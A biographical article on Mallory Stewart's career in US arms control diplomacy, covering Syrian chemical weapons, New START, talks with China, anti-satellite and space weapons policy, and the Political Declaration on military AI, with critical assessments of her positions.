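# Mallory Stewart: arms control lawyer and US Assistant Secretary of State

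## Government lawyer, laboratory manager and White House adviser, 2002–2022

Mallory Stewart is an American lawyer who was Assistant Secretary of State for arms control from April 2022 to January 2025, under President Joe Biden. For most of the previous twenty years, she worked on arms control as a lawyer and then a policy official at the State Department, a manager at Sandia National Laboratories, and an adviser at the National Security Council, the White House body that helps the president decide security and foreign policy.

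Arms control means agreed limits on weapons, or on how states test, deploy or use them. Some limits are set by treaties, which are binding under international law and which a US president can normally ratify only with the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Others are political commitments, which are public promises that a government can break without violating any law, though doing so damages its reputation. These can be agreed more quickly than treaties but are also easier to abandon. Risk reduction has the more modest aim of making war by mistake less likely, through hotlines or advance notice of missile launches, without limiting arsenals.

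Verification is how states check whether others are keeping an agreement. They inspect each other's sites, exchange data and watch from satellites.

Stewart went on to run the part of the State Department that does this work, the Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance (later Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability). The Arms Control Association's *Engaging China and Russia on Arms Control* (2024) describes the bureau's job as carrying out existing agreements, making sure that states comply with them, and negotiating new ones. The bureau also drafts the annual Compliance Report, in which the government tells Congress which countries it believes are breaking their commitments. Other departments review the draft, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur. In October 2021 the bureau had 87 full-time staff in Washington, 23 per cent fewer than in January 2017, according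 to Stewart's answers in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Nominations* (2021), the record of her confirmation hearing. The equivalent of ten and a half people checked compliance with the chemical weapons ban, and one and a quarter with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

### The Office of the Legal Adviser

Stewart studied at Harvard College and Stanford Law School, then practised law at Sullivan & Cromwell. She left in 2002 for the State Department's Office of the Legal Adviser, partly, she said in her *Opening Statement for Mallory Stewart* (2021), because of the attacks of 11 September 2001. From 2004 she handled arms control and nonproliferation treaties there. Her work covered sanctions, weapons of mass destruction, missile defence and space, according to her official Sandia National Laboratories biography, *Mallory Stewart*, and she gave legal support to the American team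 that negotiated New START, the nuclear treaty with Russia.

A lawyer in such a negotiation turns the bargain into text and checks it against domestic law and the treaties already in force, but doesn't normally decide what the government will offer. Much of the work is choosing verbs, since "shall" usually creates an obligation and "will" may only record an intention. The lawyer also advises whether the agreement needs the Senate's consent.

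Stewart was the lead lawyer for the delegations that negotiated missile defence agreements allowing the United States to build and operate interceptor bases in Poland and Romania. The Polish agreement dates from 2008, and a 2010 protocol replaced the large interceptors originally planned with a land-based version of a smaller naval interceptor. Romania signed its agreement in 2011. Such agreements do not limit weapons, but they bear on arms control because Russia has long regarded American missile defences as a threat to its own deterrent. In 2021, a senator asked Stewart whether Russian or Chinese inspectors might visit American missile defence sites. She told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that nobody had decided to seek such visits, and that the United States had promised to get a host country's approval before even raising the idea with Russia.

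### The Syrian chemical weapons framework

The best-known agreement of her years as a lawyer is the US–Russian Framework for the Elimination of Syrian Chemical Weapons. On 21 August 2013 the Syrian government attacked a rebel-held suburb of Damascus with sarin, a nerve agent. The US government counted more than 1,400 dead, a figure Stewart used in the 2021 article *Defending Weapons Inspections from the Effects of Disinformation*. The United States threatened military action. Syria then admitted to having a chemical weapons programme, which it had denied, and agreed to join the Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans making, possessing or using such weapons.

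John Kerry, the American Secretary of State, and Sergei Lavrov, the Russian foreign minister, agreed the Framework in Geneva on 14 September 2013. Syria had a week, rather than the Convention's usual thirty days for new members, to list its agents and munitions by type and quantity and to say where it stored, made and researched them. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), the body that implements the Convention, were to finish their first round of visits by November. Syria was to destroy its equipment for producing the agents and filling munitions by the same month, and to eliminate everything else by the middle of 2014.

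Two governments can't bind a third by an agreement between themselves. Syria's obligations came from its own accession to the Convention, a decision of the OPCW's Executive Council, and Resolution 2118, which the UN Security Council adopted on 27 September 2013. Stewart told senators that her work had included the legal measures at the UN and the OPCW.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, the ingredients used to make them. The OPCW's Executive Council wanted the most dangerous chemicals out of the country by 31 December 2013 and the rest by 5 February 2014. Syria missed both dates and a later target in April, and the last shipment left on 23 June 2014, more than four months late. The OPCW announced in January 2016 that the whole declared stock had been destroyed, about eighteen months after the Framework's deadline.

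Many governments suspected from the start that Syria had not declared its whole stock, and the attacks continued. Much of the later evidence concerns chlorine. Its use reveals little about hidden stocks because chlorine is an ordinary industrial chemical that becomes a banned weapon only when someone uses it as one. But OPCW investigators concluded in April 2020 that Syrian aircraft had dropped sarin as well as chlorine bombs on the village of Ltamenah in March 2017, as Mohammed (2021) reported for Reuters in *Biden taps lawyer Mallory Stewart for U.S. arms control post*. This was fourteen months after the declared stock was destroyed, so Syria had either kept some sarin or its precursors, or made more. The Framework removed a very large quantity of chemical weapons from a country at war, but it did not eliminate Syria's chemical weapons capability.

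It is less clear how much of the Framework was Stewart's work. The White House, in *President Biden Announces Seven Key Nominations* (2021), called her the lead lawyer and "one of the primary architects" of the Framework. Sandia National Laboratories also describes her as lead lawyer. In a written answer to the Senate, Stewart said more modestly that she was "involved in the negotiations". Her contribution was evidently substantial, since the State Department gave her its 2014 Award for Excellence in International Security Affairs for the work, but none of these accounts identifies a provision she drafted or a position she argued for. "Lead lawyer" seems safe, but "architect" is less certain because it comes from an administration presenting its own nominee.

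### Deputy Assistant Secretary, 2015–2017

In 2015 Stewart moved from legal advice to policy when she became Deputy Assistant Secretary of State for Emerging Security Challenges and Defense Policy. She oversaw the arms control bureau's office for emerging security challenges and its office for chemical and biological weapons. By her own account, she led talks on space security with allies and partners, and supported Frank Rose, then the Assistant Secretary, in a similar dialogue with China. She also ran production of the Compliance Report and briefed Congress and foreign governments on its findings.

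In May 2016 she took part in an event on similar problems, which the American Society of International Law announced as *Common Challenges to Diverse Security Threats* (2016). It addressed whether law and policy could cope with non-state armed groups and with dual-use technologies, which have both civilian and military purposes. Chlorine in Syria is a clear example of dual use.

### Sandia and the article on disinformation

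Stewart left the department in 2017. She spent time as a nonresident fellow at the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, and taught at Georgetown University. She also joined Sandia, a US government laboratory based mainly in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and managed by a Honeywell subsidiary for the National Nuclear Security Administration. She rose to senior manager for global nuclear security and nonproliferation and directed the laboratory's Cooperative Monitoring Center. The Center brings together scientists from different countries, including countries on poor terms with one another, to do joint research, develop verification technology and train people to use it. Stewart later told senators that the job had taught her the technical side of verification.

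She wrote the 2021 article while still running the Center. It appeared in *AJIL Unbound*, the online companion to the *American Journal of International Law*, and is about what happened to the inspectors' findings on Syria after the inspectors published them.

The OPCW set up a Fact-Finding Mission in April 2014 to investigate reports of new chemical attacks, and by September it had confirmed repeated use. It found that bombs containing chlorine had been dropped from the air, and witnesses consistently mentioned helicopters. Only the government had aircraft in that war, so many observers took the finding as proof that it was responsible. The OPCW and the UN issued further reports over the next years, some of which explicitly named the government.

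Syrian, Russian and Iranian officials and news outlets responded with many rival accounts. They said videos of victims were fake and the children in them were acting. They produced testimony to contradict the inspectors and pointed to the smaller attacks that terrorist groups had carried out. The accounts did not have to be consistent. Stewart thought they worked by confusing people, which gave governments and the public an excuse to look away. She thought the campaign had been an almost complete success for Syria, and that others had already copied it to deflect blame for the poisoning of Russia's perceived enemies.

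She feared most for the treaties themselves. A state accepts limits on its own weapons partly because it expects to find out if others cheat, and expects cheating to have consequences. If nobody believes the inspectors, governments lose both expectations and go back to relying on themselves for security.

Stewart herself raises the obvious objection that Russia has a veto in the Security Council and might have protected Syria whatever the public believed. She replies that other countries have overcome such obstacles before, and cites the sanctions that the Council tightened on North Korea in 2016. That example is weak, because no permanent member vetoed those sanctions, whereas Russia and China vetoed a resolution to sanction Syria over chemical weapons in February 2017. Later events also point to the veto. The inspectors' reports evidently persuaded enough governments to act in the OPCW,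 where no country has a veto, and in April 2021 its member states voted to suspend Syria's voting rights in the organisation. Disinformation may still have weakened public pressure for stronger action, but the Syrian case does not show that it was the main obstacle.

Her remedies are based on how people come to trust one another. Inspectors should explain who they are and what they do to people who have never heard of them. They should publish as much of the underlying evidence as they can, admit any interests that might bias them, and correct mistakes quickly and openly. Organisations such as the OPCW and the International Atomic Energy Agency should be able to explain and defend each other's work, since people tend to trust those their acquaintances trust. She offers the Cooperative Monitoring Center as a model, and a note to the article discloses that she was its director.

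Stewart grants that these measures will not stop people from spreading falsehoods, that money for such work is short, and that governments will go on shielding themselves and their allies regardless. She blames public indifference for the lack of action, but gives no evidence that joint research between specialists changes what the wider public believes. Her advice on openness and correcting errors is still sound, because an inspectorate that conceals a mistake gives its enemies something true to use against it.

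### The National Security Council and New START

In January 2021 Stewart joined the National Security Council under Biden. As a senior director there, with the additional title of special assistant to the president, she was responsible for arms control, disarmament and nonproliferation. She ran the meetings in which departments worked out a common position on these subjects.

The first matter was urgent because the New START treaty was due to lapse on 5 February 2021, though it could be extended by up to five years. In force since February 2011, the treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic (long-range) nuclear warheads each. It covered missiles on land and in submarines, and heavy bombers. Each country could deploy up to 700 of these and have up to 800 launchers and bombers in total, deployed or not. To verify this, each could make up to eighteen inspections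 a year on the other's territory, and the two exchanged data and notifications about their forces.

In October 2020 Russia said it could accept a Trump administration proposal to freeze the size of both arsenals, together with a one-year extension. The deal fell through, Stewart later told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, partly because Russia treated American attempts to define a "warhead" and discuss verification as unacceptable extra demands. Biden instead chose the full five years without further conditions, and the extension took effect on 3 February. Stewart had been in her post for about two weeks, so she probably had little influence on the decision.

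Stewart defended New START to the senators, saying that relations with Russia had worsened since 2010 and that this made verifiable limits more valuable, because they let the United States judge how large its own forces needed to be. She also acknowledged that the treaty did not cover Russia's 1,000 to 2,000 non-strategic, or shorter-range, nuclear weapons. It covered Russia's new Avangard hypersonic glide vehicle and would in time cover the Sarmat heavy missile, but not two nuclear-powered systems. The administration planned to use the five-year extension to negotiate about all of these weapons. The treaty now ran to February 2026, although Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

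At a summit in Geneva on 16 June 2021, Biden and the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, agreed to begin talks on strategic stability, a condition in which no nuclear power has a strong reason to strike first or to race for more weapons. Wendy Sherman, the Deputy Secretary of State, led the American side. The delegations set up two working groups, one on the aims of future arms control and the other on weapons and actions with strategic effects. The American priority was the Russian weapons that New START did not cover, while Russia wanted to discuss American missile defences and precision-guided weapons, NATO exercises near its borders, and American nuclear weapons in Europe. Stewart said in October that she was "cautiously optimistic" about progress in some areas.

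### Nomination and confirmation

The White House announced on 2 July 2021 that Biden intended to nominate Stewart as Assistant Secretary. It had not sent the nomination to the Senate by 6 July, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Ex-Sandia Nonpro Manager Headed to State Department Arms Control Post* (2021). The Foreign Relations Committee held her confirmation hearing on 5 October.

Much of the hearing concerned when the United States would use nuclear weapons. A country with a no-first-use policy pledges never to use them before an enemy does, while one with a sole-purpose policy declares that they exist only to deter a nuclear attack and, if necessary, to respond to one. As a candidate, Biden had favoured a sole-purpose policy. American governments had for decades preferred to leave the matter ambiguous, partly to reassure allies who also rely on American protection against conventional, chemical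 and biological attack. The Defense Department was then conducting a Nuclear Posture Review, which would examine the options.

James Risch of Idaho, the committee's senior Republican, asked whether Stewart knew that allies strenuously objected to a change. She acknowledged only that they had concerns. He repeated the question several times, and she answered that allies could hardly object to a policy that nobody had chosen yet. Risch told her he was disappointed and that she would have to do better to win his vote. Her caution is understandable, since the president had not yet decided, but Risch had asked what allies were saying. She could have answered that without prejudging the review, and she had admitted to seeing some of the reporting on it.

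At the hearing, Ted Cruz of Texas asked whether she personally supported no first use. She said the country should look for ways to reduce the role of nuclear weapons while keeping its commitments to allies credible. When he repeated the question in writing, she answered only "No."

She was more definite where the question was legal or technical. She agreed that Russia had carried out nuclear tests with some explosive yield since declaring a moratorium. She would not say that China's build-up violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and noted that the latest Compliance Report had not found a violation either. She wrote that the Outer Space Treaty does not prohibit a weapon that enters orbit but comes down before completing a full circuit, even with a nuclear warhead, because the treaty bans only placing such weapons in orbit. Asked about emerging technologies, she wrote that artificial intelligence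 might help leaders understand a crisis and avoid escalation but carried risks, and that the government should work out whether norms of responsible behaviour could apply to it.

The Senate did not act on the nomination before the end of the year and returned it on 3 January 2022. Biden resubmitted it the next day. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Business Meeting* (2022) records that the committee approved her by 12 to 10 on 8 March, twelve days after Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Risch voted no. He acknowledged that the State Department had recently shared more of its consultations with allies, but he was not convinced that the administration was listening to those allies, and he held Stewart's advisory role against her. Rand Paul of Kentucky was the only Republican to support her. If he had voted no, the vote would have been a tie, like the one minutes earlier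 on the nominee for Legal Adviser.

The full Senate confirmed her by voice vote on 29 March, so no roll call recorded senators' positions. Josh Hawley of Missouri said in a *Vote Explanation* (2022) that he would have opposed her. Stewart took office on 18 April 2022. The post had had no Senate-confirmed holder since June 2019.

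## Assistant Secretary: nuclear talks and weapons in space, 2022–2025

Congress created Stewart's post in November 1999, as Assistant Secretary of State for Verification and Compliance. "Arms Control" was added to the bureau's name in October 2010, according to the U.S. State Department's *Assistant Secretaries of State for Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance*. The bureau's head leads delegations and speaks for the government abroad, but does not decide what the president will offer another nuclear power. The bureau reports to the Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security, according to the State Department's *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security*. Bonnie Jenkins held that office in Stewart's time. The main American proposals of these years came from the White House, and Stewart's job was to pursue them with other governments and defend them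 in public.

On 13 November 2023 the department renamed the bureau Arms Control, Deterrence, and Stability. According to the official announcement, quoted in Global Security Review's *The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification, and Compliance Has Been Renamed*, the bureau would still negotiate and verify agreements. Its duties also included extended deterrence, the American promise to protect allies, with nuclear weapons if necessary.

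### Russia and New START

Satellites can photograph a missile silo but can't show how many warheads the missile inside carries. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) describes several ways the treaty dealt with this. Twice a year, each country declared its warhead total and the number of missile warheads at each base. Up to ten times a year, inspectors could visit a base, be told how many warheads each deployed missile there carried, then choose one missile and count its warheads. The two governments also notified each other when missiles entered or left service, because their warheads did too.

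The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. In August 2022 Russia barred them from resuming, complaining that its inspectors had trouble reaching American sites. The treaty's joint commission was to discuss the dispute in Cairo that November, but Russia called off the meeting the day before. On 21 February 2023 Putin announced that he was suspending the treaty. He said Russia would not return until the United States cut off support for Ukraine and brought Britain and France into arms control talks, as Bugos reported in *Russia Suspends New START* (2023). The treaty's declarations and notifications ended a week later.

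The treaty has no clause allowing suspension, according to Arms Control Today's *World Faults Russia’s New START Suspension*. The United States therefore told Russia that the suspension was legally invalid and that Russia remained bound by the treaty. It also stopped sending its own detailed data and, from 1 June 2023, most notifications. Stewart's bureau defended these steps as lawful countermeasures in the U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023). International law lets a state injured by a breach stop meeting some of its own obligations to press the other side to comply. The United States kept publishing its overall totals, and Russia said it would stay within the treaty's limits.

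On 2 June 2023, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, offered Russia talks without preconditions on nuclear risks and what should replace New START when it expired in February 2026. Putin's spokesman called this "important and positive", but by August Russian diplomats were saying that nuclear talks couldn't be separated from the wider conflict. The United States sent its offer in a diplomatic note in September. Russia rejected it in writing in December, calling the proposal "unacceptable" and citing NATO and Ukraine, according to Flatoff and Kimball (2024) in *Russia Rejects New Nuclear Arms Talks*. Foreign Minister Lavrov publicly repeated the refusal in January 2024, saying that talks were impossible while Washington gave Ukraine military support, as Isachenkov (2024) reported in *Russia’s foreign minister rejects a US proposal to resume talks*. Russia made no counterproposal,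 and the two countries held no negotiations on a successor to New START while Stewart was in office.

Stewart regarded the suspension as an attempt to use the treaty as leverage over Ukraine. She told a South African audience in May 2023 that it would not work, and that Washington and Moscow had kept nuclear stability separate from their other disputes for more than half a century, according to the text of her talk, *Assistant Secretary Mallory Stewart’s Lecture at the South African Institute* (2023). But President Carter asked the Senate to put aside the SALT II treaty in January 1980 because the Soviet Union had invaded Afghanistan, and the Biden administration itself broke off strategic stability talks with Russia in February 2022 over Ukraine. Her practical point, that limits on nuclear weapons are most useful between countries that might fight each other, is stronger. A government that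 waits for good relations before negotiating will have no limits when it most needs them.

The Arms Control Association noted that Russia's last declaration, in September 2022, gave a total of 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. A very small increase would break the treaty, and small increases are the hardest to detect from a distance. The State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed within the limit in 2022 and 2023, but with verification gone, it couldn't confirm this. In its report on 2024, released in Stewart's last days in office, the department expressed high confidence that Russia had not engaged in large-scale activity above the limits, but said Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number for parts of the year. It still saw no threat to American national security.

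In April 2024, Stewart told the Arms Control Association that American intelligence had been able to confirm its belief that Russia was within the caps at the end of 2023. This sounded surer than the department's published finding, which was only that Russia "likely did not exceed" the warhead limit. She added that, without the treaty's procedures, the government couldn't be as confident as before.

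Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, criticised the later finding from the opposite direction, asking in effect how the United States could know that any excess was small if it could no longer monitor compliance. The two judgements are compatible, because loading hundreds of extra warheads would take months of activity at many bases, which satellites and other intelligence would probably detect, while adding a few to missiles already in service might leave no trace. But the evidence is in a classified annex, so the public has to take the government's word for how many extra warheads could go undetected. The department also conceded that even a full return to inspections would not have removed all doubt about the exact number of warheads.

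### China and no first use

China had never accepted limits on its nuclear arsenal, so Stewart sought only risk reduction with Beijing. On 6 November 2023 she met Sun Xiaobo, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department, in Washington, the first such meeting in almost five years. The Defense Department expected China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, compared with about 500 at the time. The United States had roughly 3,800 and Russia 4,500, according to Kuramitsu (2023), *China, U.S. Hold Rare Arms Control Talks*.

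The Americans proposed that the two countries notify each other of missile launches, set up a crisis hotline, and agree on ways to keep their activities in space from interfering with each other. Stewart called launch notification a minimal step and pointed out that China already had such an agreement with Russia. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *China and the United States Hold Consultations on Arms Control and Non-proliferation* (2023) lists the Non-Proliferation Treaty, export controls, chemical and biological weapons, and space among the subjects discussed, but doesn't mention China's build-up or the American proposals. A senior US official told Reuters the next day that the Americans hadn't learned anything new.

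China made its own proposal in February 2024. Sun (2024), in *Remarks by Director-General Mr. SUN Xiaobo at the High-Level Segment*, called on the nuclear powers to negotiate a treaty on mutual no first use or issue political statements to that effect. China has promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first.

Stewart said she had many questions about how the promise fitted with so large a build-up and with China's apparent move towards launch on warning, which means firing missiles when sensors detect an incoming attack, before it lands. China had said in 2019 that it did not need that ability and that having it would contradict its policy. The build-up is plausibly consistent with the promise, since a bigger arsenal is more likely to survive an enemy's first strike and so doesn't show an intention to strike first. Launch on warning is harder for China to reconcile with the promise,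 because a false alarm could lead it to use nuclear weapons first while believing that it was retaliating.

Daryl Kimball and Carol Giacomo, who interviewed Stewart for the Arms Control Association's magazine, told her that her account of the Chinese response was confusing. They asked whether China's no-first-use proposal wasn't a sign that Beijing wanted to discuss risk reduction, even if it preferred a different starting point. Stewart said that the United States would engage if China wanted to talk about the questions its proposal raised, but that American proposals should be part of the same conversation. She said that China had put forward nothing at the November meeting and that no-first-use was the only proposal she had heard of since.

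The interviewers had a point. American officials complained that China would not engage, yet *China Silent on U.S. Risk Reduction Proposals* (Liang and Kuramitsu, 2024) reports that Jenkins told senators in May that departments would still have to discuss the no-first-use proposal. Stewart also did not mention that the Nuclear Posture Review, which had taken up much of her confirmation hearing, had rejected both no first use and sole purpose in 2022. The United States could discuss the Chinese proposal, but it could hardly accept it without reversing its own policy and alarming its allies.

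A warmer reply may not have achieved much. China gave no substantive answer to the three American proposals and declined to schedule another meeting. On 17 July 2024 it said publicly that it was holding off further talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan, as Liang (2024) reported in *China Ties Nuclear Talks to Taiwan Arms Sales*. Like Russia, it had made nuclear talks depend on American weapons for a third party. Six days later China published draft elements of a treaty in its Foreign Ministry's *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative* (2024). Each party would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another and could withdraw if its supreme interests were in danger. The elements include no verification measures, and it is hard to see what measures would work, because inspectors cannot check how a government will behave in a war.

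Stewart could offer somewhat more at the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating body in Geneva, where members had long failed to start talks on banning the production of fissile material for nuclear weapons. The United States backed a Japanese group promoting a ban. In return for progress, it was willing to discuss guarantees that nuclear powers would not attack countries without nuclear weapons, which China also wanted an agreement on. Stewart was not especially optimistic. The interviewers also asked whether the administration should say plainly that it would seek the Senate's consent to the treaty banning all nuclear tests, which the United States has signed but not ratified. She replied that pressing for a vote before opinion in Congress changed would only repeat the old stalemate.

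### The pledge on anti-satellite tests

In November 2021 Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with a missile fired from the ground. The test left about 1,500 pieces of trackable debris and endangered the seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *U.N. Approves Resolution Not to Conduct Destructive ASAT Tests*. On 18 April 2022, the day Stewart took office, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not carry out destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. Stewart had the task of persuading other countries to join the pledge.

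On 7 December 2022 the UN General Assembly called on all states not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles. The resolution passed by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Destructive direct-ascent anti-satellite missile testing*, 2022). It is not legally binding (Foye and Rosa Hernández, *UN First Committee Calls for ASAT Test Ban*, 2022), but it asks states to contribute to binding agreements on preventing an arms race in space (Via Satellite, 2022). Of the four countries that have destroyed a satellite with a missile, the United States voted for the resolution, Russia and China voted against it, and India abstained.

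By April 2024, 37 countries had gone beyond a vote by making a national commitment or passing some form of domestic legislation. Stewart hoped more would write the ban into their own law, which she thought would make an international treaty easier to negotiate later. The American commitment was a policy statement that a later president could withdraw.

She returned to the subject in a 2026 podcast, the Ralph Bunche Institute's *Are we entering an arms race in outer space?*, where she said that nobody had carried out such a test since the resolution, whereas one had happened every couple of years before. The lack of tests is encouraging, but the earlier ones were less regular than she suggested. China destroyed a satellite in 2007 and the United States did so in 2008, but no other country did until India in 2019. A few years without a test are therefore normal and can't show that the resolution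 is working. The pledge also allows other kinds of tests. Russia had fired the same type of missile several times at empty points in space before 2021, and it could do so again without creating debris or going against the resolution.

### The Russian satellite

A much more serious threat became public in February 2024, when Mike Turner, the Republican chairman of the House Intelligence Committee, prompted the disclosure that Russia was developing a new anti-satellite weapon. American officials said it involved a nuclear device. Putin denied intending to put nuclear weapons in space.

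Stewart gave new details on 3 May at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington. She was the first senior State Department official to link the concern to a particular satellite already in orbit, according to Breaking Defense's *New details emerge of Russia’s potential nuclear space weapon*. Russia said that the satellite was there to test electronics. Stewart replied, according to the transcript in CSIS's *The Nuclear Option* (2024), that no other spacecraft used the satellite's orbital region. She added that radiation there was higher than in ordinary low orbits but too low for the accelerated testing that Russia described. Such tests expose parts to a much stronger dose than they would normally receive, so that engineers can learn quickly how the parts will hold up over years.

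Outside analysts soon identified the satellite as Cosmos 2553, launched by Russia in February 2022 and orbiting at about 2,100 kilometres. Some thought its main purpose might be to observe the Earth, according to *FAQ* (Samson and Walton, 2024). The facts Stewart gave cast doubt on Russia's explanation but don't establish what the satellite was for, because a false cover story could hide either an ordinary military mission or preparations for a nuclear one. The case for the nuclear programme rests on intelligence that the government did not release. Stewart herself said only that Russia "may be considering" nuclear weapons for use against satellites, and added that it had not deployed one and that there was no imminent threat.

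Such a weapon would threaten satellites mainly through radiation. An explosion in orbit would immediately damage the circuits and solar panels of satellites in its line of sight. It would also release charged particles that, trapped by the Earth's magnetic field, could keep damaging satellites in low orbit for months. When the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above the Pacific in 1962, the radiation disabled at least six satellites, a large share of those then working. Today an explosion would also damage Chinese, Indian and Russian satellites, and Stewart used this to argue that the issue was not just a dispute between the United States and Russia.

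The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit but not developing them. The United States and Japan therefore drafted a Security Council resolution that reaffirmed the ban and called on states not to develop such weapons. On 24 April 2024, thirteen of the Council's fifteen members voted for it, China abstained and Russia vetoed it. Russia had wanted to add a call to keep all weapons out of space. It put forward its own resolution in May, which failed with seven votes for and seven against.

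Stewart said that the veto was hard to reconcile with Putin's denial. It raises suspicion, since a country with no such programme would have lost little by voting yes. But Russia had campaigned for a wider ban for years, and had an obvious motive to block an American text widely seen as aimed at it.

When asked what would settle the matter, Stewart acknowledged that it would be very hard to confirm that Russia had ended the programme, and pointed to the Syrian Framework as the kind of solution needed. The comparison is discouraging because Russia, which helped put pressure on Syria in 2013, was now the country under suspicion.

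### The argument over a space weapons treaty

Russia's amendment drew on a draft treaty that Russia and China had proposed in 2008 and revised in 2014. The draft would ban placing weapons in space and using or threatening force against objects there. Russia's reason, given in a concept note published by Space Security Portal (2023), is that the Outer Space Treaty does not cover conventional weapons, so a state may legally put them in orbit.

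Stewart's first objection, as she put it in 2024, was that the draft did not define a weapon. This was wrong, because the 2014 text (Space Security Portal 2014) defines a weapon in outer space as an object, or part of one, "produced or converted" to destroy, damage or disrupt its target. In 2026 she said, more accurately, that the definition was limited. Her underlying objection still holds, because the definition depends on what the builder intended. Any satellite that can manoeuvre can ram another, and one built to inspect or repair satellites could also disable them. An observer on the ground may be unable to tell whether such a satellite is a weapon until it attacks.

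She also complained that the draft covers only weapons based in space, not the missiles and lasers on Earth that can attack satellites. Russia had boasted of such lasers. The Space Review's *The 2014 PPWT* made the same criticism, and Reaching Critical Will's *Russia and China table new draft treaty to prevent weapons in space* noted that the revised text still did not appear to ban anti-satellite tests. The draft would prohibit a state from using a ground-based missile against another state's satellite, but not from building, testing or keeping one.

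Finally, she argued that nobody could check compliance. Liu, in slides defending the draft, answers that a treaty can do without verification, as the Outer Space Treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention do. The biological weapons example is weak, because the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining that convention. The Outer Space Treaty is harder for Stewart to dismiss, because she called it the backbone of space law and worked hard to uphold it. It has no verification system, and she had just explained how difficult it would be to confirm that Russia was respecting its aims. The resolution she defended in the Security Council also asked states not to develop certain weapons, with no means of checking. If those rules are worth having, a lack of verification isn't enough reason to reject a new one.

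Stewart proposed starting instead with rules on conduct that most governments agree is harmful and that others can see. Other states can see a missile rising from the Earth or a cloud of debris, and can usually work out who was responsible. She said that once states had agreed on several such rules and on what the terms meant, they could turn them into a treaty. She denied that the United States opposed binding agreements in principle.

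The pledge is a political commitment and is not legally binding. Most of the governments that joined had no anti-satellite missiles to test, and Russia and China stayed out. The pledge also takes no weapons out of service. The United States gave up little by making it, since it had already shown in 2008 that one of its naval missile defence interceptors could destroy a satellite, and it kept the interceptors.

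Some of this also applies to the Russian–Chinese draft, which would leave every ground-based missile in place. Violations of a ban on destructive tests would at least be plain to everyone, and the ban addresses debris, which harms all users of space even in peacetime. Stewart's approach is weaker on how to get from such a ban to a treaty. The weapons that most worry governments are satellites whose purpose is hidden, and agreeing not to create debris does not help them find out what another country's satellite is for.

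## Military AI and the Political Declaration, 2023–2026

Stewart also spoke for the United States on military uses of AI, where her government again preferred political commitments to treaties. On 25 May 2023 she told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that AI could help armed forces manage supplies and give commanders a clearer picture of the battlefield, leading to fewer mistaken attacks and civilian deaths. She said it might also solve some hard verification problems. But in a passage quoted in *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), she warned that AI can produce information that is wrong, lacks context or is "completely made up". She also warned of badly designed or poorly tested systems, and of users who don't understand the systems' limits.

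These dangers can arise even without autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with no further human action. An officer who trusts a false intelligence summary, for example, can order a disastrous strike with an ordinary weapon. The Political Declaration, the main American initiative on the subject, therefore covers every military use of AI, whereas most earlier diplomacy had dealt only with autonomous weapons.

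### The Declaration and its two texts

The State Department released the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at a summit on military AI hosted by the Netherlands and South Korea. Under Secretary Bonnie Jenkins described the American approach as "responsible speed", meaning that armed forces should pursue the benefits of AI while keeping its use safe and lawful. The summit also produced a vaguer "call to action", which 57 governments, including China, endorsed. Boulanin writes in *Governing the impact of artificial intelligence on international peace and security* that the organisers had listed governments as endorsers unless they opted out.

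The final version followed in November. Under the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, states should take steps such as legal reviews to make sure their use of AI complies with international law. Senior officials should oversee the systems with the gravest potential consequences. Each system should have a well-defined use, and states should test it for that use throughout its life. They should also train its operators and have safeguards, such as a way to switch it off, in case it behaves unexpectedly.

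Steene and Jenks (2023) write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a commentary on the text, that these measures apply to payroll and promotion software as well as to weapons. Shawn Steene, a Pentagon adviser, had helped to develop the Declaration. They add that a measure on auditing concerns only a state's own defence staff and gives outsiders no right to see anything. Endorsing states promise to publish "appropriate information" about how they carry out the measures, but each decides for itself what is appropriate. The Declaration has no verification system, and one would be hard to design. Inspectors can count the missiles on a base, but they can't easily tell what the software inside them does, and an army could change that software after the inspectors left.

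The final version has ten measures, down from twelve in the February version. One of the measures dropped was that states "should maintain human control and involvement" in all actions critical to decisions about using nuclear weapons, as the Washington Examiner's *Artificial intelligence should not control nuclear weapons use, officials say* reported at the time. The final text does not mention nuclear weapons. Shanahan (2025) notes the omission in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* but does not give a reason for it.

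American policy on this point probably hadn't changed. The United States, Britain and France had made the same promise in a UN paper in 2022, and in November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the lost clause also covered the actions that inform a decision, such as judging whether a warning system has detected a real attack. Nazir and Imtiaz note in *The Algorithm and the Bomb* that the 2024 agreement dealt only with the launch decision. An AI system that wrongly reported incoming missiles could lead a president to start a nuclear war even if humans kept full control of that decision.

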